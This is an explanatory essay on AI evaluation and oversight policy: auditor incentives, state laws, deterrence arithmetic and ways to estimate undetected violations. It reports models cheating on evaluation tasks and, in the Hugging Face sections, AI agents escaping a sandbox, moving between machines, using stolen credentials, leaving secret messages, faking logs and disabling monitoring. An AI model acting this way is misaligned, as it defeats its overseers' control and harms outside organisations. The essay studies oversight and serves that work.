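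| Length of task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 16 hours | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 64 hours | 10 | 50 | 40 |

If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate falls from 70 percent on 4-hour tasks to 40 percent on 16-hour tasks, and the time horizon is about 10 hours. If the evaluator discards those attempts, the model succeeds on 57 percent of the remaining 16-hour tasks, and the time horizon is about 20 hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the model completes half of the 64-hour tasks, and the time horizon is 64 hours.

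With a capability threshold at 16 hours, the first method would let the developer release this model without further safeguards, and the other two would not. Counting cheating as failure can understate what the model could do, because it might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may have cheated on the ones it found hardest.

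A developer that chooses the method after seeing the results can choose whether its model counts as having crossed the threshold. It would lose that choice if its framework specified the method before the test.

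## Who pays the auditor, and what a violation costs

A developer that tests its own models decides how hard to test and how to count an unclear result. An outside auditor can take some of those decisions out of the developer's hands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent auditing separates safety verification from commercial incentives. It adds that government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

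Those testers work for governments, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays a private auditor and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report would end the contract after the first year, the firm would lose $4 million in profit by writing one, even if its fee for that year's audit doesn't depend on what it finds. Companies can also look for a lenient auditor from the start, so a firm known for strictness may never get the contract.

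Auditors can be lenient without taking bribes or knowingly lying. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also describes Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

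### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most of these plants hire a private firm to do it. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

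The regulator already certified auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

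The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made *back-checks*, meaning that they independently repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings to test whoever had first reported them. The visits were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.
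- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges back-check a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

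Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent of plants above it. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks show that the bunching came from auditors inventing readings slightly below the limit, not from plants cleaning up just enough to comply. The auditors' figures alone could not have distinguished between the two. Auditors presumably chose readings near the limit because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an impressive one.

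Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest firms.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, according to a separate survey around six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

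The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, probably because accurate reports exposed them to severe penalties that plants slightly over a limit rarely faced. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for readings more than ten times the limit.

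The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Nothing similar happened in the comparison group. This is some evidence on the effect of accuracy pay, but it is weaker than the main comparison because every auditor in the reformed group got the new terms at once. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

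### What would work for AI evaluations

Random assignment and central payment can be used whatever the auditor measures. A government could collect a fee from every large developer, pay evaluators from the pooled fees, and assign them at random from an approved list. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one.

Far fewer firms could be assigned to AI developers, however. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms working in its first year, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. Some of them have worked for, or want to work for, the developers they would test. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need this kind of start-up time, assignments might have to last longer than a year. Longer assignments would also give the evaluator more time to grow close to the developer.

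Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluation. Two laboratories that sample the same wastewater with the same method should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that somebody was careless or dishonest. Two competent AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An evaluator that spends longer looking may also find a dangerous ability that others missed. If its pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, it would have a reason to stick to standard tests and stop early.

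Paying auditors for accuracy therefore makes more sense for questions with a definite answer. A back-checker could check whether the developer ran the tests it listed, whether the logs match the published scores, and whether the promised filters were on. It could also rerun a fixed test with the original software on the same version of the model.

For open-ended tests, a back-check can give evidence of poor work but not of good work. If a second team quickly breaks a safeguard that the first team called robust, the first team probably did poor work. If the second team can't break it either, both may have missed the same weakness. Regulators could still use evidence of poor work to decide which evaluators to keep on the list.

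### Paying auditors who find nothing

The Gujarat reform rewarded accurate measurements. An alternative is to reward auditors for catching violations, but this can fail if developers watch how good their auditors are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why with a formal model.

In Bova and colleagues' model, each auditor chooses whether to invest in good testing tools. A careful auditor pays one unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a careless auditor catches none. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to develop safely, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart. The government can pay auditors in one of two ways. Under a bounty, an auditor gets *g* for each unsafe company it catches. Under what the paper calls a vigilant incentive, an auditor gets *g* for every company it audits,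 but the government takes the payment back if the company is unsafe and the auditor fails to catch it.

With *g* at 1.2, the auditor's profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

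The first row matters most because a careful auditor that deters companies from cutting corners earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor collects it only when it catches someone. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful auditor keeps its payment because the companies are safe.

If *c* is the extra cost of careful auditing and *p* is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company anyway, careful auditing pays when

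*g* > *c* / (1 − *p*²).

If *p* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If careless auditors caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 times that cost.

The second row shows why the scheme doesn't produce permanent good behaviour. Once companies are safe whether or not auditors are careful, a careless auditor earns more than a careful one, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. Raising *g* makes more auditors careful, but in the model it also leads them to punish companies for risks that society would accept. The 2024 version of *Both eyes open* adds that the benefit is weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, which matters because there are fewer than about 10 companies at the frontier.

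This incentive depends on the government discovering the violations that auditors miss. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it instead discovered a missed violation with probability *m*, a careless auditor would keep its payment the rest of the time, so the payment *g* would have to exceed *c*/*m*, where *c* is the extra cost of careful work. If *m* were 20 percent, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, the payment would have to be more than five times that extra cost. An audit firm might also refuse to enter a business in which one missed violation could wipe out its income.

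The model is about auditors' effort, whereas the main problem in Gujarat was false reporting. In the model, auditors never hide a violation they find. But bounties can encourage false reporting too, because they give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. Bova and colleagues point out that a reputation system can work like a bounty without anyone intending it. If AI evaluators win future work mainly by announcing alarming discoveries, a team that tests a safe model thoroughly and finds nothing gains little.

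### Illinois' audits from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require independent yearly audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large enough to qualify, a developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and examines the developer's internal controls. The Act requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so auditors can check commitments that were previously voluntary.

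Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee. Latham & Watkins note that the developer may pay the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the results. The developer must also give the auditor reasonably necessary access, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which described the bill before the governor signed it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the National Law Review.

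| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Whether pay can depend on the findings | Plants could arrange it | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Routine back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None listed by the National Law Review |
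| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The state and the public, with redactions |

On the two most important points, Illinois resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. The ban on payment by results removes the crudest form of pressure, but an auditor that is too critical can still expect to lose next year's contract. Publication is an advantage, because researchers and journalists may notice a report that contradicts other evidence. How much they can check will depend on what the developer redacts.

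### California, the White House and embedded evaluators

California has focused on the supply of auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor.

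A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. The auditor would check a system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". Designation should keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's regulator had also certified the auditors who wrote the false reports.

According to the Associated Press, the voluntary White House accord signed on 29 September 2026 also covers a board committee and an external auditor. No court can enforce the accord. If each company chooses its own auditor, the accord will have the same weakness as the Illinois law, and unlike that law, it carries no fines.

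In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive arrangement in which developers let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and he committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator would have far better access than a yearly auditor, because they could see a model while the developer was still training it and might notice tests that never appear in a published report.

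But evaluators who spend months working alongside a developer's staff may come to share their view of the risks. They would be more independent if someone other than the developer selected and paid them, and if they could report to a regulator without the developer's permission. Without those protections, the developer could remove an evaluator who became inconvenient, and outsiders might never learn why.

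As of December 2026, none of the three public schemes has required a completed audit. Illinois' audits are more than a year away, and the White House accord's deadline for internal controls hasn't passed. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), most California laws take effect in the January after they pass, so the two new ones probably will too. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has embedded any evaluators yet.

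### When a fine deters

Even a perfectly honest auditor changes little if a violation costs less than it earns. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*detection rate* × *penalty* > *gain from the violation*.

The detection rate is the share of actual violations that becomes known. Nobody has a good figure for AI developers, and estimating one requires separate methods. The condition is still useful because some penalties are too small to deter violations even if every violation is detected.

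Suppose a developer can gain $10 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework promises. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is less than five hours' revenue. In Illinois, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if the state caught every violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the developer would still gain $9 million from the first violation and $7 million from each later one of the same size.

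If the law allowed a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the same developer could be fined up to $600 million. Since 10 divided by 600 is about 0.017, the fine would deter the violation if the detection rate exceeded about 1.7 percent. This assumes that the authorities impose the maximum. If they usually imposed a tenth of it, the detection rate would have to exceed about 17 percent.

Illinois' fines can still deter violations that save little money and are easy to detect. If a developer skips an audit that would cost $500,000, it risks a $1 million fine, and the attorney general will know that no report arrived. The fines are weakest against concealment, because a developer may gain a lot from it and may be unlikely to get caught.

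A violation can also damage a company's reputation. If the detection rate is 50 percent and the fine is $1 million, the $10 million violation stops being worthwhile once exposure would cost the developer another $19 million in lost business. That is about 0.1 percent of a $20 billion turnover, so for a large developer the publicity could easily matter more than the fine. But customers react only to violations they hear about, and they may not care about those. A security breach that exposes their data is more likely to drive them away than a missing test for biological weapons.

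A developer that keeps violating the law and has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year has about a 40 percent chance of being caught at least once in ten years. But if it gains $10 million from each violation, its total fines in Illinois will always be less than its total gain, because each further violation adds at most $3 million to the penalty. Fines can exceed the gain if one decision breaks several duties. For example, a developer that skipped a safeguard might also publish a false statement about it and fail to report the incident that followed. If the state could prove five separate violations, the maximum penalty would reach $13 million, and a detection rate above 77 percent would deter the original decision.

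Finally, a state that discovers a violation must still prove it. Safety frameworks are often vague, and Illinois protects statements about risk that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the state won only half of the cases it detected, the turnover-based fine would need a detection rate of 3.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. Vague duties can also make a cautious developer do more than the law requires, because it can't tell exactly what is required. A developer with good lawyers and a tight launch date may instead decide that the same wording lets it do less.

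## Measuring a reform when nobody investigates

The detection rate determines how well a fine deters, and it also determines what a count of violations can show about a reform. If every recorded violation is genuine, then

*recorded violations* = *actual violations* × *detection rate*.

Suppose developers commit 40 violations a year and the authorities detect 10 percent of them, so 4 go on record. A reform then halves the violations to 20 and pays for more investigators, who detect 30 percent. Recorded violations rise from 4 to 6, so a newspaper could report a 50 percent increase in misconduct even though the actual number of violations fell by half.

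The mistake is easy to correct if someone knows how much the detection rate changed. Recorded violations rose by a factor of 1.5 and the detection rate by a factor of 3, so actual violations fell by half (1.5/3). This calculation needs only the ratio of the two detection rates, but estimating the number of violations is harder because it requires the rate itself. If the detection rate is between 10 and 50 percent, 6 recorded cases mean anywhere from 12 to 60 actual ones.

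If nobody investigates, the number of recorded violations is zero before and after the reform, whatever developers did. Investigators can also miss every violation by chance. If they have a 10 percent chance of catching each violation, independently of the others, they will miss all of 10 violations about 35 percent of the time. The table shows how many violations there must be for the chance of catching none to fall below 5 percent.

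| Detection rate | Violations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

### California's first year with SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no public finding that a developer broke it appears to exist as of December.

The first known complaint came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have added those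 safeguards before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, but that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

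The dispute is about what the framework required and what the model could do. Anyone can read the framework, but only someone with access to OpenAI's internal test results could properly assess what the model could do. The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The public record would be the same whether the office had investigated and found nothing, was still investigating, or had never started.

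The state also had little capacity at the time. A week after the complaint, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and a safety report to compare with it. A vaguer framework would have given the group less to check the report against. Such complaints may therefore be most common against the developers that disclose the most, and ranking developers by number of complaints could put them in the wrong order.

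### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently reasoning that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

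SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and defines four kinds. Two involve death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attack involved nothing on that scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

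That last definition comes closest. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear on this, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state agreed that no report was due. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

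His answer settles whether OpenAI had to report the attack. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its own framework and tell the truth about its safeguards, and his answer does not settle whether it did. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Outside investigators couldn't settle the matter either. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to records from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did during those 18 days, but it provides little evidence about whether the company had broken any rule.

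In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. If legislators made such incidents reportable, the official count would rise even if developers became more careful. The first year of reports could serve as a new baseline, but it could not be meaningfully compared with 2026.

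### From inquiry to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he was by then also looking into other security incidents at OpenAI and the cyber risks its models pose.

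The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office.

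The state's two claims are under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, but a court could rule for the state without deciding whether OpenAI had violated SB 53. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

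After a year, SB 53 has one public complaint with no known outcome and one very serious incident that its reporting rule didn't cover. That record is consistent with either full compliance by every developer or many violations.

### How the count depends on the search

OpenAI's figure is high partly because it searched for incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity by its agents and was going through about 50 petabytes of training and test data. The search used about 7,000 AI chips, cost more than $500,000 a day and could take months. A developer that did not search might list far fewer incidents even if it had just as many.

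Anthropic and Meta also reported breakouts of their own over the summer. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a new disclosure framework that favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, which should raise its count of disclosed incidents again.

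The total also depends on the unit of counting. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents and more than 17,000 separate actions. A regulator has to choose one unit before comparing developers or years.

In a letter of 3 August, fifteen other states' attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the attack and of any earlier intrusions by its models (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). This could help with later estimates, because a developer or regulator can search old logs with better tools only if somebody has kept them.

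*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy by trusting companies to manage risks and giving government the means to check their claims. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first year supports that recommendation, since most of what is known about the Hugging Face attack came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to admit.

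### Bunching and repeated tests

Researchers in other fields have developed several ways to estimate misconduct that nobody reports. One is to look for bunching, which involves counting the cases in narrow bands on either side of a threshold, fitting a smooth curve to the bands further away, and comparing the bands near the threshold with that curve. Suppose a rule covers models that score 60 or more on a danger test, and most two-point bands contain about 10 models. If 17 models score 58 or 59 and only 3 score 60 or 61, about 7 have probably moved below the threshold.

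Checking whether scores cluster near a threshold requires a known threshold, precise scores and many models. With few models, a band that normally holds one or two can easily hold four by chance. As with the French firms that reported 49 employees, a cluster shows that developers responded to the threshold, but not whether they changed their conduct or only the figure they reported.

Comparing a public test with a private one gives better evidence of gaming. If scores rise by 20 points on a public test after a government starts rewarding high scores on it, and by 5 points on a comparable private test, then 15 points of the gain are specific to the public test. The private test has to be equally difficult and cover the same abilities in the same proportions, or the gap will partly measure differences between the tests. Even then, the comparison doesn't show intent, because test questions often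 end up in training data by accident.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used a similar comparison to detect cheating by teachers in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They looked for Chicago classrooms where test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers. Either pattern can arise innocently, but the two together are much harder to explain without cheating. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because a teacher who changed answers carefully would have left no such pattern. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

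*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes how the school system then allowed a test of the method, in which officials retested about 120 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the regular exam. Scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning in the classrooms flagged for cheating, but changed little in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Without the retest, the answer patterns would have been good grounds for suspicion but not proof.

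A regulator could do the same with AI models by giving each one a fresh version of a required test soon after release. It would have to use the released model and check that the developer hadn't changed it in the meantime. But Jacob and Levitt could learn what an ordinary pattern looked like from thousands of classrooms, while frontier developers release only a few models a year.

### Random checks and insider reports

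Random back-checks can estimate how common misreporting is, because the checked cases represent the unchecked ones. Suppose developers file 100 reports, and a regulator repeats the measurements behind 20 of them, chosen at random. If 3 prove false, the best estimate is 15 false reports out of 100. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 to 38, which is wide but far more informative than a list of complaints. If all 20 are accurate, as many as 14 percent of all the reports could still be false.

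The regulator needs access to the original model and records, and a measurement that a second team can repeat. Developers must not know which reports the regulator will check. In artificial tests not fitted to any real firm's data, *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that a company that knows the audit schedule can report honestly in audited periods and misreport in the others.

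Whistleblowers and incident reports can reveal things that a random check would almost never find, such as an instruction to delete a bad result, as long as somebody knows about the problem and feels able to report it. But the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of violations, because it also depends on how safe employees feel and what they think is worth reporting. SB 53's protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who stumbled on a problem in another team might have less protection, so a lack of reports from engineers would be weak evidence that there were no violations.

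Two incomplete lists of incidents can give a better estimate of the total than one. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose a developer's own log contains 80 losses of control, and outside researchers, working separately, find 20, of which 10 are also in the log. Since the log contains half of the incidents the researchers found, it seems to contain about half of all incidents, so the total is about 160. (Only the 80 resembles a real figure.) The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, and too high if the researchers deliberately look where the developer didn't.

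### Estimating the detection rate

Jonathan Feinstein, an economist, found a way to estimate violations and detection together. In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), he starts from the fact that a violation goes on record only if somebody commits it and somebody else detects it:

P(recorded) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation).

Feinstein lets the probability of a violation and the probability of detection depend on different things. Whether a developer skips a safety test might depend on how close its launch date is, while detection might depend on which inspector it gets. He then estimates both probabilities together by finding the values that best fit the pattern of recorded and unrecorded cases. He also applied the approach to tax returns, where some government examiners found much more evasion than others.

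Suppose a regulator assigns inspectors to companies by lottery. Inspector A records violations at 12 percent of her companies and Inspector B at 4 percent. The lottery makes their companies similar, so B must detect about a third as many violations as A. If A misses nothing, 12 percent of companies commit violations, but if she misses half, 24 percent do. The data give the ratio between the inspectors' detection rates. Estimating the actual violation rate requires a further assumption, either about the mathematical form of the probabilities of violation and detection or about how much the best inspector misses.

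The method fails if the regulator sends its best inspectors to the companies it suspects most, because those companies' worse conduct will then look like greater skill on the inspectors' part. It also can't be used if there are no investigations at all.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) uses a natural experiment to supply the missing assumption. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients had to hire new auditors and faced suspicion from investors and regulators. Frauds that had started before the collapse were therefore much more likely to come to light at these companies than at others. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the difference in discovered fraud reflects the difference in scrutiny.

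They estimated that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95 percent range of 7 to 14 percent. The true detection rate would be lower if some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden even under this scrutiny, and higher if those clients had committed more fraud than other companies.

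OpenAI's search of its old logs could support a similar estimate. If the company published when each incident happened and when staff first noticed it, outsiders could calculate the share it had caught at the time. For example, if OpenAI had noticed 8 of 80 incidents promptly, its original detection rate would have been at most 10 percent, since the later search may have missed some too. Comparing OpenAI with a developer that hadn't searched would be much less useful, because the two companies run different tests on different models.

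### Replacing the person who reports

A government can also take control of measurement away from the people it judges. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, 2022) studies a case in China, where the government judged local officials partly on air quality readings that they could influence. The national government then introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically, starting on different days in different cities.

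The researchers made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, jumped by an average of 35 percent and stayed higher. Real pollution doesn't change that much overnight, and satellite measurements showed no similar jump. The old readings had therefore captured only about three-quarters as much pollution as the new ones. Anyone who looked only at the official figures would have thought the reform had made the air worse.

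An AI regulator could require software that automatically logs the compute used in training, or every attempt by an agent to reach an outside system. It should expect the recorded figures to jump on the first day, and would learn more by running the old and new systems side by side for a while. Unlike air pollution, though, an AI agent may be able to interfere with its monitor, so an automatic log of its behaviour is reliable only if the agent can't reach it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

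### Eight companies and many reforms

Even a perfect measure of misconduct may not show what caused a change, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a lottery picks one of eight companies for a reform, and that company then improves the most. If the reform did nothing, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. This calculation is a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results under every possible outcome of the lottery. The p-value is the share of those results at least as favourable to the reform as the actual one, which here is one in eight.

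| Companies covered, out of 8 | Possible groups | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which they can't get if a law covers only one of eight companies. They can if it covers four, and the p-value is smallest when all four improve more than every other company. If the law covers all eight, there is no comparison group. Testing a hundred models from the same eight companies doesn't solve the problem, because models from one company share its staff, methods and managers.

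The calculation also assumes that duties are assigned by lottery, which no legislature has done for AI. SB 53's heavier duties apply to the developers with the most revenue, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways. Even without the law, the largest companies might have improved faster than the others or got into more trouble. A regulator that had to cover everyone eventually could still draw lots for the order in which companies start. With eight companies starting one at a time, there are 40,320 possible orders, so chance would be very unlikely to produce a consistent improvement at each company's starting date.

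Reforms also overlap with each other and with other events. During 2026, California's law took effect, the federal government began classified testing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, EU fines became possible, and six companies signed the White House accord. If developers are more careful in 2027, any of these could be the reason. Comparison with an unaffected company would help to separate their effects, but most leading developers sell in California and Europe and follow the same news. Chinese developers are less exposed to American law, but they make a poor comparison because they face different customers, regulators and chip supplies.

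### Simulated developers

In a computer simulation, researchers can change one rule and hold everything else fixed, which no government can do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator then publishes scores, and the customers, regulator and funders react. The decisions of the developers, the regulator and the funders are made by language models in one version and by simple rules in another.

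Dave and colleagues used it to test the effect of keeping an evaluator's tests private. They measured the gap between each benchmark's score and how well the developer's model served the customers to whom that benchmark was most relevant. When language models made the decisions, replacing public tests with private ones reduced the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

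In the simulation, the gap can widen because a private test weights the underlying abilities slightly differently. Suppose a developer's model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and a public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. The model's score is 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 65, although the model is no better for doctors. The ability scores and the private weights are invented, but Dave and colleagues found this mechanism for clinical reasoning. Different weights can create a gap or hide one, which can mislead anyone who estimates gaming from the gap between a public and a private test.

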